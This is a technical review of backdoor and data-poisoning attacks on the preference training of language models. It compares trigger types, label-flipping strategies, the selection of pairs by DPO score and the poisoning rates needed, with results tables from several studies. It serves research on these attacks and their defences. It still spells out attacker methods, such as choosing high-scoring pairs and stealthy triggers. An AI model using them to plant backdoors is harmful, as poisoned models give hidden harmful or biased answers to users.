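| Poisoning rate | Poisoned pairs (approx.) | GPT-4 rating, random | GPT-4 rating, selected | Reward drop, random | Reward drop, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43 | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 212 | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 425 | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 1,701 | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2,127 | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

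Without figures for an unpoisoned model, the best available baseline is the 0.1% row, where the 43 poisoned pairs probably had no effect. Random poisoning at 0.5% and 1% was no more harmful than this baseline. Adding the trigger lowered the reward by 0.08, which is practically no difference.

With 212 selected pairs, the GPT-4 rating was 3.42, almost the same as with 1,701 random ones. By this measure, selection cut the number of poisoned pairs needed to an eighth. Selection looks slightly less effective by the clean reward score, which dropped by 2.46 with the 212 selected pairs and by 3.02 with the 1,701 random ones.

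The table's GPT-4 rating of 2.93 for random poisoning at 5% looks odd. It is lower than the 3.43 at 4%, even though the reward drop is larger. The rating at 5% is also exactly 2.93 after two, four and five epochs, while the reward drop doubles. This may be noise or a copying error, but either way the 2.93 probably understates the effect of random poisoning.

The other two models show the same pattern with different thresholds. The next table gives their reward drops after five epochs. The same clean reward model, based on Llama 2 7B, scored all three models, so the drops are comparable.

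| Poisoning rate | Mistral, random | Mistral, selected | Gemma, random | Gemma, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.14 | 1.62 | −0.12 | 2.49 |
| 1% | 0.58 | 4.57 | 1.80 | 5.00 |
| 4% | 3.01 | 6.22 | 5.25 | 5.98 |
| 5% | 3.57 | 6.85 | 6.27 | 7.23 |

Even with selected pairs, poisoning 0.5% of the data gave Mistral at best a weak backdoor, which became strong only at 1%. Gemma was the easiest to poison. At 4%, random pairs worked nearly as well as selected ones on Gemma, so selection matters mainly when the attacker can alter very little data.

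### What the DPO score measures

The *DPO score* of a pair is the reward margin that DPO implies:

$$m = \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l)$$

As before, $\rho_\theta$ is the chat model's probability for an answer divided by the SFT model's. Pathmanathan and colleagues computed $m$ with a model they had trained on the clean data, then poisoned the pairs with the highest values. In those pairs, clean training had most increased the probability of the safe answer relative to the harmful one.

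To see why these pairs are useful to an attacker, consider the gradient of the DPO loss, which determines each training step. For a single pair it is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term gives the direction that makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights the step. An honest pair with a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.05 because the model already ranks the answers correctly. Swapping the labels changes the margin to −3 and raises the weight to 0.95. A pair with a margin of 0 has a weight of 0.5 whichever answer is marked as chosen.

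Swapping the labels of some pairs works against the attacker. If the margin is −1, the clean model already scores the rejected answer above the chosen one, so the swap reinforces the model's existing preference. Rando and Tramèr's clean reward models agreed with only about three quarters of the labels in this dataset, so perhaps a quarter of random swaps have this effect. Selection by score avoids these pairs, which probably explains part of its advantage.

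The weight is only part of the explanation. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of numerical features, minus a term that depends only on the prompt. In this model, swapping a pair's labels shifts its gradient by $\beta v$, where $v$ is the difference between the features of the two answers. Because the weights before and after the swap always add up to 1, the shift stays the same throughout training, and its size depends only on how different the two answers are.

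The definitions that Yang and colleagues use also connect this shift to the DPO score. If $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ stands for the parameters before DPO and $\theta$ for those after clean training, then

$$m = (\theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}) \cdot \beta v$$

The right-hand side measures how far the shift points along the path that clean training took. Because training moves the parameters against the gradient, swapping a pair's labels pushes the model back along that path in proportion to the pair's score. In the simplified model, swapping the labels of the highest-scoring pairs therefore undoes the most safety training. Real language models are more complicated, and this derivation leaves out the trigger, which should confine most of the damage to triggered prompts.

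Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried more elaborate ways of selecting pairs. Comparing each pair's gradient with the dataset's average gradient worked better than random selection but worse than the DPO score. Using this comparison to filter high-scoring pairs weakened the attack at low poisoning rates. With 1% poisoning, Mistral's reward dropped by 2.82 after five epochs, compared with 4.57 when pairs were selected by score alone. They also tried spreading the poisoned pairs over different subjects, in case the highest-scoring pairs all concerned one kind of harm, but this did not consistently help.

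### What the 0.5% figure requires

To poison the 212 pairs, the attacker needs the complete clean dataset, a copy of the model that the victim will train, and the ability to alter the highest-scoring pairs no matter who wrote them. Someone who publishes a preference dataset might have all of this. A dishonest annotator might have time to poison 212 pairs in a few days, but one who sees only their own conversations lacks this access, so the results for random poisoning are a better guide to what that annotator could do.

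An attacker who doesn't know which model the victim will use could select the pairs with a different model. To see how well this might work, Pathmanathan and colleagues compared the pairs that each model ranked highest. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%, or about 47 pairs, compared with about one expected by chance. Llama 2 had almost no overlap with either.

They didn't report an attack on one model using pairs selected by another, so we don't know how much less effective that attack would be. Even with low overlap, both models could select pairs that contrast a firm refusal with a very harmful answer, and either set might still work better than random pairs.

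### More epochs, a lower beta and no trigger

The attack also depends on training settings that the developer chooses, and more epochs strengthened the backdoor. For Llama 2 with 4% random poisoning, the reward drop was 0.41 after two epochs, 1.67 after three and about 3 after four or five. With 0.5% selected pairs, it was 0.78 after two epochs, and the GPT-4 rating was 2.09, barely above the 1.99 for random pairs. A developer who stopped after two epochs would therefore have had a much weaker backdoor than the headline figure suggests.

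Lowering $\beta$, which sets the penalty for drifting from the SFT model, also made Llama 2 more vulnerable at poisoning rates of 4% and 5%. This is because the margin $m$ is $\beta$ times the gap between the two log-ratios. A margin of 1 requires a gap of 10 at $\beta = 0.1$, the value in the main experiments, but a gap of 20 at $\beta = 0.05$, so the model must move further from its starting point to reduce the loss by the same amount. The same applies to honest pairs, so raising $\beta$ as a defence would also weaken the safety training.

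The trigger itself had the largest effect. Pathmanathan and colleagues ran a version of the attack on Mistral 7B that swapped labels but left the prompts unchanged, to make the model harmful on every request. This needed about 25% of the data, or roughly 10,600 pairs, even when the pairs were selected by DPO score. Random selection needed about 50% for the same effect. Backdoor attacks with far fewer pairs, chosen at random, outperformed the selected attacks without a trigger.

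Without a trigger, the swapped labels contradict the honest ones on the same kind of prompt, and the model follows the majority. If an attacker swaps half of all labels at random, the data contain no information about which answers are safer, so the 50% attack seems to work mostly by erasing the safety training. A trigger lets the model satisfy both sets of labels by treating triggered prompts differently. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider a 25% attack impractical for a real attacker and conclude that developers should check whether anyone has tampered with the prompts.

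### A fixed sentence on a larger dataset

*AdvBDGen* provides a second set of results for a static trigger under DPO. As a baseline for their own attack, Pathmanathan and colleagues put "Now answer the question." in front of randomly chosen prompts from BeaverTails, a Peking University preference dataset with 75,077 training pairs. The table shows how well this trigger worked for classification and for text generation.

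| Result with the fixed sentence | 1% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, attack success rate | 68% | 89% | 90% | 94% |
| Text generation, attack success rate | 50% | 58% | 61% | 63% |
| Text generation, GPT-4 rating | 2.63 | 2.68 | 3.32 | 3.61 |
| Text generation, reward drop | 3.96 | 5.12 | 5.50 | 6.19 |

Using five times as much poisoned data raised the attack success rate by 26 percentage points for classification but by only 13 for generation. With 5% of the data poisoned, the trigger still failed on more than a third of the generation prompts.

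The 50% success rate at the lowest poisoning rate, 1%, also needs a baseline. An attack counts as successful if the reward drops by more than the average drop for an unpoisoned model plus one standard deviation. If the unpoisoned model's drops follow a bell curve, about 16% of prompts would count as successes without any backdoor, so the trigger itself would account for closer to a third of prompts than half. Counting every answer that GPT-4 rated above 2 as a success gave similar rates, between 51% and 66%.

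Even so, a third of the prompts is much more than the harmless-base study would suggest, since random poisoning at 1% had no visible effect on Llama 2 in that study and very little on Mistral. Several differences between the two experiments could explain the discrepancy.

The results conflict partly because of how they were measured. Both studies had GPT-4 rate harmfulness on the same five-point scale, and their scores were close. At 1% poisoning, the fixed sentence on BeaverTails scored 2.63 and random poisoning of Llama 2 on harmless-base scored 2.20. At 4%, the scores were 3.32 and 3.43. An average rating just above 2 can include a fair number of harmful answers among the refusals, and a success rate makes them visible.

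The number of poisoned pairs also differed, since one percent is about 750 pairs in BeaverTails and 425 in harmless-base. This can't be the whole explanation, because 1,701 random pairs in harmless-base produced a reward drop of 3.01 in Mistral, less than the 3.96 in the table above. The triggers differed too, in wording and position. A whole sentence at the start of a prompt might be easier to learn than a trigger at the end.

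Results in the published version of *AdvBDGen* (2026) suggest that the choice of dataset matters at least as much as the choice of static trigger. Pathmanathan and colleagues repeated the comparison on Anthropic's 42,537 pairs, with Mistral 7B as the target. With a fixed sentence as the trigger, the reward drop stayed below 1.6 at every rate up to 5%, compared with 6.19 on BeaverTails. The earlier study had reached 3.57 with the same model and dataset at 5%, so there is no sign that the fixed sentence is inherently a stronger trigger. However, reward scores from different studies aren't strictly comparable, and the length of training may also have differed.

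### Learning a preference without acting on it

A model trained with DPO can rank the attacker's answer first and still seldom write anything like it. The October 2026 experiment with negative opinions of AI shows how wide this gap can be. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Yixin Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B with DPO for one epoch on Anthropic's preference data, with 10% of the pairs poisoned.

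The trigger in this experiment is the topic of artificial intelligence, however the user words it, so it is semantic rather than static. In each poisoned pair, the chosen answer expresses a negative view of AI, and the rejected answer gives similar information without that view.

| Result | Pythia-2.8B, before DPO | Pythia-2.8B, after DPO | Qwen2.5-7B, before DPO | Qwen2.5-7B, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
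| Poisoned training pairs with the attacker's answer more probable | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 99.6% |
| New AI prompts with a negative answer | 1% | 30% | 1% | 7% |

Qwen learned the attacker's preference slightly better than Pythia, but its answers followed that preference far less often. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because DPO optimises only the relative preference between two answers.

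A made-up example shows how that could happen. Suppose that during training the log-probability of the chosen answer falls from −60 to −65, while that of the rejected answer falls from −50 to −80. The chosen answer is now the more probable of the two. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 2.5 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.08, so training looks like a success, but the chosen answer has become about 150 times less likely. The loss favors raising the probability of the chosen answer, but when two answers share much of their wording, lowering the probability of the rejected one can lower that of the chosen one too.

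Wu and colleagues didn't publish the separate probabilities, so nobody can check whether this happened. They measured the preference on the training pairs and the behaviour on new prompts, so a simpler possible explanation is that the models memorised the pairs without learning the rule behind them. If so, the models would also have ranked new pairs poorly, and a test on unseen pairs would distinguish the two explanations.

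The same paper reports success rates of 82% to 100% for supervised fine-tuning, which directly raises the probability of the attacker's answer. Those experiments used different tasks and models, so the contrast with DPO is only suggestive. Each result also comes from a single training run.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports another weak result for DPO. Its attack has no static trigger and uses ordinary user feedback to plant false information. With 10% of 2,000 pairs poisoned, the planted answer appeared in 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open-ended answers. The researchers first tried KTO, a related method that learns from ratings of single answers, and found comparable effects, so the weakness is not specific to DPO's loss.

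It is unclear how far these results carry over to a static trigger. A fixed string is a much simpler cue than a topic, and the harmless-base experiments show that DPO models can act on one. But a developer or attacker who judges a backdoor only by how the model ranks the training pairs could badly overestimate its strength.

### DPO compared with PPO

The abstract of the AAAI paper contrasts 0.5% for DPO with at least 4% for PPO, but the DPO figure is for selected pairs and the PPO figure is for random ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues wrote in their preprint that with random pairs in both methods, DPO was no more vulnerable than PPO, and the attack succeeded against both at around 4% to 5%.

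For Llama 2, DPO and PPO appear to be vulnerable at similar rates of random poisoning. Pathmanathan and colleagues treat two epochs of DPO as equivalent to one epoch of reward model training followed by one of PPO. After two epochs of DPO with random poisoning, the reward drop for Llama 2 7B was 0.41 at 4% and 2.12 at 5%. Rando and Tramèr's PPO backdoor appeared between the same two rates in the same family of models. Gemma, however, had a drop of 4.72 at 4% after two epochs of DPO. The difference between Gemma and Llama 2 is larger than any between DPO and PPO in these experiments, so a threshold for one model is a poor guide to the threshold for another.

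The preprint also compares DPO and PPO directly at 10% random poisoning. Two epochs of DPO and the equivalent PPO training produced similar distributions of clean reward scores. But both attacks already work at about half that poisoning rate, so this test could not have revealed a difference in how much poison they need.

The methods seem to differ in whether choosing which pairs to poison helps the attacker. Rando and Tramèr's "oracle" attacker picked pairs by the reward margin of a clean reward model, a measure much like the DPO score, and at 0.5% this made the attack weaker. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages protect it against efficient attacks. That can't fully explain the difference, because the oracle attack had already failed to help in the first stage, when the reward model learned from the poisoned pairs with a loss of the same form as DPO's. At 3%, the oracle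 attack did help. The two studies also used different measures, since one counted how many rankings the trigger reversed and the other scored the chat model's answers.

Theory also doesn't clearly support the view that DPO is more fragile. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculated how many poisoned pairs an attacker needs to turn a model into a chosen target model. Their results suggest that the further the target is from the original model, the more DPO tends to stay close to the original, compared with RLHF that uses a reward model. A model that complies with every harmful request is presumably far from one that has learned to refuse.

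Nika and colleagues studied simplified models and an attacker who can construct almost any pairs they want, and they didn't test triggers. Their version of DPO also adds a penalty on parameter changes that the standard loss lacks, and this penalty may itself limit how far an attacker can move the model. Their analysis is therefore a reason to doubt that DPO is always easier to poison, but it gives no estimate for a trigger such as "SUDO".

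None of these studies ran a proper comparison of DPO and PPO, which would train the same model with both methods on the same poisoned pairs, at several poisoning rates below 5%, and measure the answers in the same way. It would also have to test PPO on selected pairs, because the claim of an eightfold difference depends on that case.

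## Experiments with ordinary words as triggers

A developer who searches a preference dataset for odd words may find the trigger "SUDO", so some researchers chose triggers that are already common in the data. These are harder to spot, but ordinary users can activate the backdoor by accident, and unpoisoned pairs containing the same words weaken the link the attacker wants the model to learn.

*BadNL* (2020) had already shown this trade-off in sentiment classifiers, using verb tenses as one type of trigger. A rare tense, as in "will have been losing", produced the attacker's label almost every time. With the present perfect ("has lost"), which 44% of the IMDB film reviews already contained, the attack success rate and the accuracy on clean reviews both fell by about 10%. On a dataset where 5.3% of the texts contained the present perfect, the success rate fell by only 0.5%.

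### Longer answers to "How" questions

The RankPoison attack (Wang et al., ACL 2024) flips labels so that the model gives longer answers to questions starting with "How".

The attacker chooses which labels to flip in three steps. First, the attacker lists the pairs in which the prompt contains "How" and the rejected answer is longer than the chosen one, because flipping these labels rewards length. A clean reward model then scores both answers, and the attacker keeps the pairs with the closest scores, where a flipped label should do the least damage to the safety training. Finally, the attacker flips the labels of the remaining pairs with the largest difference in length.

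Wang and colleagues wanted to preserve the safety training so that a developer's safety tests would show nothing unusual, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues picked pairs to undo that training.

The experiments tested the attack on LLaMA-7B. After SFT on 52,000 example answers, a reward model was trained on the harmlessness labels of PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset from Peking University, and then used for PPO. The attack flipped 5% of the labels. A comparison run flipped 5% at random from the list made in the first step. A separate moderation model judged whether the answers were harmful.

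| Model and test prompts | Reward model prefers the longer answer | Average answer length (tokens) | Answer longer than the clean model's | Reward model prefers the safer answer | Clean reward score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, with "How" | 32.89% | 65.27 | – | 70.97% | 3.57 | 1.87% |
| Clean, without "How" | 43.55% | 62.26 | – | 69.72% | 2.32 | 8.49% |
| Random flips, with "How" | 58.63% | 67.08 | 45.90% | 62.65% | 2.75 | 9.70% |
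| Random flips, without "How" | 44.04% | 61.29 | 37.62% | 70.05% | 1.58 | 19.60% |
| RankPoison, with "How" | 64.82% | 80.82 | 70.15% | 60.15% | 3.49 | 2.61% |
| RankPoison, without "How" | 44.32% | 71.09 | 54.37% | 70.09% | 2.02 | 14.26% |

With the trigger, the poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean model on 70.15% of prompts, and the average answer grew by about 16 tokens, or 24%. Random flips strongly affected the reward model but had almost no effect on the chat model, adding only 2 tokens to its answers.

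The clean model refused "How do you hotwire a car?" in 88 tokens, and the backdoored model refused it in 110. The backdoored model refused "Can you help me hotwire a car?" in 56 tokens. The user gets a longer refusal, which is a very mild consequence for a backdoor.

The experiment also shows that a static trigger can work even if it occurs in many honestly labeled pairs. Fewer than a quarter of the prompts in the dataset contain "How", so the attacker flipped more than a fifth of the labels on those prompts. The other labels were honest and often contradicted the flipped ones. With "SUDO", every pair containing the trigger has the attacker's label.

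The evidence for "How" as a trigger is limited. Wang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate, base model and dataset only for a version of RankPoison that has no trigger and aims to lengthen every answer, so these tests don't show how much poisoned data the "How" backdoor needs. The version without a trigger needed a poisoning rate of at least 3%. At 5%, it lengthened 73% of the answers from LLaMA-7B and 74% from LLaMA-13B, but only 50% from OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta.

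### The effect on other questions

Without the trigger, the poisoned model still gave the longer answer on 54.37% of prompts. Chance is below 50% here because two answers can have the same length. The model with random flips wrote almost the same average length as the clean model on these prompts, and it gave the longer answer on only 37.62% of them.

On average, RankPoison lengthened answers by about 9 tokens without the trigger and 16 with it. The effect therefore leaked to questions the attacker had not targeted, where it was more than half as large as on targeted questions.

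Poisoning raised the reward model's preference for longer answers by 32 percentage points on "How" questions and by less than 1 point on other questions. The backdoor was therefore quite specific to "How" questions in the reward model and spread to others during PPO.

One plausible reason is that nothing in the training discouraged long answers to prompts without the trigger. A model that complies with harmful requests when "SUDO" is absent loses reward, so training pushes it to distinguish triggered prompts from the rest. A model loses little reward for a slightly longer refusal, so one that learns to give longer answers to "How" questions can keep doing so on other prompts. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

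The share of harmful answers also rose, from 1.87% to 2.61% on "How" questions. Unexpectedly, it rose more on other questions, from 8.49% to 14.26%, even though the reward model ranked answers to these questions as accurately as before. Random flips led to more harmful answers (19.60%), so the attacker's selection did limit the damage. A developer with a clean model for comparison would still notice the increase, but a developer with only the poisoned data would have no such model.

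The attacker also cannot control who sets off the backdoor. "How" is one of the most common ways to start a question, so ordinary users will trigger the misbehavior often. This suits Wang and colleagues' attacker, who wants to raise the bills of as many customers as possible, but it would defeat an attack that depends on a trigger only the attacker knows.

### Best-of-Venom has no trigger

Baumgärtner and colleagues also avoided odd strings. They write that their attack "does not assume a trigger word", and the attacker adds nothing to the prompts, but later papers sometimes list the work with fixed-phrase backdoors. Dutta and colleagues, for instance, cite it as relying on "a small set of natural phrases".

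The attacker in this study adds new comparison pairs. Baumgärtner and colleagues had PaLM 2, a Google language model, rewrite good answers to mention the target company or group in the tone the attacker wanted. Some of the added pairs ranked these answers above poor ones, and others trained the reward model to give lower scores to mentions in the opposite tone. An attacker who can only flip labels is limited to the existing comparisons, which *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) gives as one reason why the effects of label flipping are harder to analyse.

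The experiments used two datasets. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset has about 349,000 pairs built from votes on Reddit answers, and the attack added 3,500 pairs (1%). The helpfulness part of Anthropic's data has about 44,000 pairs, and the attack added 2,000 (4.6%). The attack on the Reddit data was larger than 1% suggests, because the answers the attacker wanted also made up 5.1% of the SFT examples there.

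The next table shows how often the reward models preferred the wanted answer to the original good one, averaged over six targets.

| Dataset and wanted tone | Clean reward model | Poisoned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, positive | 30.5% | 95.2% |
| Anthropic, negative | 13.9% | 80.4% |
| Reddit, positive | 62.1% | 91.2% |
| Reddit, negative | 67.4% | 88.5% |

On the Reddit data, the clean reward model already scored the wanted answers higher about two thirds of the time, perhaps because it tended to give PaLM 2's writing higher scores than Reddit users' writing. The poison accounts for only 21 to 29 points there, compared with about 65 on Anthropic's data. Accuracy on ordinary pairs did not change on either dataset, so a standard evaluation would not have revealed the attack.

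The reward models had partly learned the name and partly the kind of text around it. When the researchers replaced each name with a similar one, such as Coca Cola with Pepsi, the preference for the wanted answers fell from 88% to 64% on Anthropic's data and from 90% to 75% on the Reddit data.

Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained an 11-billion-parameter language model with three rounds of best-of-N. The table gives the share of test prompts for which the top-ranked answer mentioned the target in the intended tone.

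| Target | Anthropic, positive | Anthropic, negative | Reddit, positive | Reddit, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antifa | 100.0% | 55.7% | 99.7% | 38.9% |
| Coca Cola | 99.9% | 11.2% | 6.1% | 2.8% |
| Pfizer | 99.9% | 0.6% | 99.5% | 18.4% |
| Planned Parenthood | 99.5% | 75.2% | 96.3% | 1.2% |
| Refugees | 99.7% | 1.9% | 33.9% | 16.4% |
| Shell | 99.9% | 52.2% | 93.4% | 3.0% |

An attack counts as successful if the share rises over the three rounds and ends at 10% or more, and 18 of the 24 attacks met this standard. Praise was much easier to plant than criticism. Attacks always succeeded when the model already produced the wanted mention more than 5.3% of the time after SFT. This fits the pattern from the PPO experiments.

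These figures are probably higher than what a user would see, because they count only the answer that a poisoned reward model ranked highest among several attempts. A user of the finished chatbot would normally get a single, unselected answer. The difference may be small where the share is close to 100%, since the model had by then trained on its own top-ranked answers for several rounds.

The most successful models mentioned the target in almost every answer, even when the prompt had nothing to do with it, so the result is a general bias in the chat model and not a backdoor. Some of the confusion may come from the paper's conclusion, which describes "installing a backdoor in the RM" (the reward model). The term makes some sense for the reward model, because a name in the answer changes the score much as "GOOD!" did for Shen and colleagues. But a user of the chatbot has no trigger that turns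 the behavior on. Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might prefer mentions on certain prompts only and leave this to future work.

### The same goal with a trigger

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) filled this gap in *PoisonBench* by using an ordinary phrase, "What do you think?", as the trigger. They also wanted models to mention a chosen name, and they added the phrase to the end of each poisoned prompt. They poisoned 3% of Anthropic's preference data, trained 22 models with DPO, and measured how much more often each mentioned the name than a clean model did.

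The trigger's effect varied widely between models. Averaged over four names, it raised mentions by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14B and by less than 1 point in Yi-1.5-9B. The effect varied as much between names. In Llama-3-8B, the same trigger raised mentions of Tesla by 6 points and mentions of Trump by 86.

Without the trigger, the frequency of the name usually stayed within 2 points of the clean model's, so this backdoor leaked far less than the "How" backdoor did. In one of the exceptions, Llama-2-13B's mentions of Starbucks rose by 25 points with the trigger but also moved by 16 points without it.

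Fu and colleagues then compared eight triggers, each meant to make the model mention Tesla. The figures are increases in percentage points over the clean model.

| Trigger | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| "energy saving mode" | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| "take a nap" | 84.5 | 95.6 |
| "think" | 56.8 | 87.7 |
| "....." | 20.6 | 1.9 |
| "please" | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| "What do you think?" | 5.6 | 64.8 |
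| ":)" | 5.1 | 48.3 |

The trigger "Energy saving mode" contains only everyday words, yet it worked about as well as "SUDO". Fu and colleagues observe that triggers tend to work best when they don't fit the surrounding text. For example, a user asking for a recipe will hardly ever end with "take a nap". The word "please", which fits in any request, barely worked.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation, since ":)" is presumably uncommon in these prompts and still failed on Llama-3-8B. The ranking might also change with another name, given how well "What do you think?" worked with Trump. But the comparison does suggest that common triggers have a second drawback, because "please" lost most of the effect, while "how" only lost precision.

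### Words that are ordinary but seldom typed

Later attacks on language models, most of them outside preference training, have the same problem. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026), which plants a backdoor directly in a model's weights, tried "here" as a trigger and found that the attack succeeded very often even on prompts without the word. With long phrases as triggers, the attack rarely succeeded when the phrase was absent, but it could also be less effective when the phrase was present, and short, rare triggers gave the best balance.

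An attacker can also require several ordinary words at once. lancopku's *SOS*, the code for a 2021 paper on the stealth of text backdoors, describes an attack meant to activate only if all the chosen words are present. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tests this approach in AI agents that leak private data. With one trigger word, the backdoor activated on 0.8% to 1.2% of 5,000 harmless queries, depending on the model. With two words, the rate fell to 0.2% to 0.3%, and the attack still succeeded on more than 94% of triggered queries.

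Even a 0.2% accidental activation rate means 2,000 activations per million queries, which may be too many if a single one could expose the attack. This is probably why attackers in recent studies still check how common words are before choosing a trigger. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) compared word frequencies in three collections of chatbot conversations and chose "dormant", a normal English word that few people type. None of these studies shows how well such a trigger would survive RLHF.

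### What longer answers and brand names leave untested

RankPoison and Best-of-Venom both target behaviour that safety training hardly opposes. Wang and colleagues chose length because they wanted a goal independent of safety. A model can write a long refusal or praise Coca Cola without breaking any rule it has learned, so neither study shows whether a common word could trigger harmful answers.

The word "How" may not work as a trigger, because many harmful requests start with it and training on the honest pairs teaches the model to refuse those requests. If just under a quarter of prompts contain the word, the attacker would have to flip about 12% of the labels in the whole dataset to match the number of honest labels on those prompts. A backdoor that did work would also be easy to find, because a safety tester who asked "How do I build a bomb?" would trigger it.

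A phrase that is rare as a whole is more likely to work as a trigger, as the harmful answers after "Now answer the question." in *AdvBDGen* suggest. Fu and colleagues also used "What do you think?" to make Llama-2-7B less harmless under DPO. The trigger lowered the model's average harmlessness score by 22.7 points, and the score changed by less than 1 point without it. When they targeted helpfulness instead, the helpfulness score fell by 37.2 points with the trigger but also changed by 12.3 points without it. These scores are averages from a reward model, so they don't measure how many harmful requests Llama-2-7B fulfilled.

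## Tests with altered and unseen triggers

The claim that static triggers are fragile can mean three things: that the backdoor stops working if someone changes the trigger slightly, for example from "SUDO" to "sudo"; that a backdoor trained with one angry sentence is not triggered by any other angry sentence; or that nobody except the attacker will ever set the backdoor off. A backdoor can be fragile in one of these ways without being fragile in the others.

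### Who activates the backdoor

Rando and Tramèr designed "SUDO" for an attacker who types the word into the finished chatbot to get past its refusals. This attacker knows the exact string, so the backdoor doesn't have to respond to anything else. A broader trigger would only make accidental discovery more likely.

Other attackers want ordinary users to activate the backdoor unknowingly, as in the attack that lengthens answers to "How" questions. The trigger then has to be something users already write, because a secret string would work only if the attacker could persuade people to type it.

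GREAT, the attack with angry sentences, is also meant for users to activate. Dutta and colleagues describe an attacker who wants a chatbot to give harmful help to "at-risk users" who ask about violence. The poisoned model should comply when a violent request comes with angry language and behave normally otherwise. Dutta and colleagues object that tokens like "SUDO" are "unlikely to appear in practice". This makes "SUDO" a poor trigger for their attack, but not for one in which the attacker plans to type it.

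### Why one angry sentence might stand in for another

GPT-4.1 wrote 4,700 angry sentences for the poisoned data and another 560 for testing. They cover six topics, such as sport, work and family, plus a general category, and they vary in tone, dialect and swearing. One example is "Oh wow, great move—just hand them our playbook next time!" Three people checked a tenth of the training sentences and judged about 97% of those angry. GPT-5 decided the unclear cases.

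Dutta and colleagues then looked for the most representative sentences. They used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, grouped the sentences with similar numbers, and took the one nearest the centre of each group. They used 100 sentences about four times each when poisoning 1% of the data, and 2,000 sentences about twice each when poisoning 10%. Each time, they added the sentence to a violent prompt and flipped the label.

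They also derive a reason to expect this to work. Let $z$ be a poisoned pair, $z'$ a new prompt with an unseen trigger and the same two kinds of answer, and $\ell$ the DPO loss. If training gives $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, the loss on $z'$ changes by approximately

$$-\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the clean training loss. A lower loss on $z'$ means that the model leans further towards the harmful answer. The loss falls when the two gradients point in similar directions, once $H^{-1}$ has given more weight to directions in which the clean loss is flat.

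Dutta and colleagues assume that if the model represents two triggers similarly, their gradients are similar too. A typical angry sentence should then affect many other angry sentences, while "SUDO" has little in common with any of them. By the same reasoning, a misspelled or reworded static trigger could also work if the model represents it much like the original. The derivation holds only for a tiny amount of poison, so it can't predict how far a trigger will generalise.

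### GREAT's results under DPO

The main experiments used one epoch of DPO instead of PPO, with the same data and the same judge, GPT-4.1. Each of the three measures used 200 test prompts. Two of the measures have the same form:

$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{the answer to } p+t_p \text{ is harmful}\big]$$

Here $P$ is a set of violent prompts, $t_p$ is the trigger added to prompt $p$, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate uses triggers from the poisoned data, while the unseen-trigger success rate uses new angry sentences. The unintended harm rate is the share of harmful answers to prompts the attacker did not target.

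The table compares the two attacks at a poisoning rate of 10%, with 2,000 triggers for GREAT.

| Model | "SUDO" model, with "SUDO" | "SUDO" model, with unseen angry sentences | GREAT model, with trained triggers | GREAT model, with unseen angry sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 51.2% | 86.1% | 85.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.2% | 53.2% | 83.9% | 82.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80.0% | 45.8% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
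| Llama-3.2-1B | 67.0% | 41.5% | 79.5% | 75.8% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.2% | 32.0% | 80.0% | 77.5% |

When each attack is tested with its own triggers, the two are about equally effective on every model except Llama-3.2-1B, where GREAT is clearly better. An attacker who intends to type the trigger would therefore gain little from using GREAT on most of these models. GREAT loses less than 4 points when the trigger sentences are new.

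The next table shows the Llama-2-7B results in more detail. It includes single angry sentences, which are static triggers like "SUDO", and a test with angry sentences about two topics absent from the training sentences.

| Poisoning rate | Trigger in the poisoned data | Trained triggers | Unseen angry sentences | Angry sentences on new topics | Unintended harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | "SUDO" | 68.0% | 48.7% | 43.4% | 23.1% |
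| 1% | One random angry sentence | 65.8% | 50.0% | – | 23.0% |
| 1% | One representative angry sentence | 67.5% | 59.8% | – | 22.2% |
| 1% | 100 random angry sentences | 63.7% | 60.1% | 61.5% | 24.7% |
| 1% | GREAT, 100 sentences | 67.5% | 65.7% | 65.2% | 23.3% |
| 10% | "SUDO" | 80.2% | 53.2% | 49.1% | 26.8% |
| 10% | One random angry sentence | 75.8% | 55.8% | – | 26.3% |
| 10% | One representative angry sentence | 76.2% | 65.1% | – | 25.9% |
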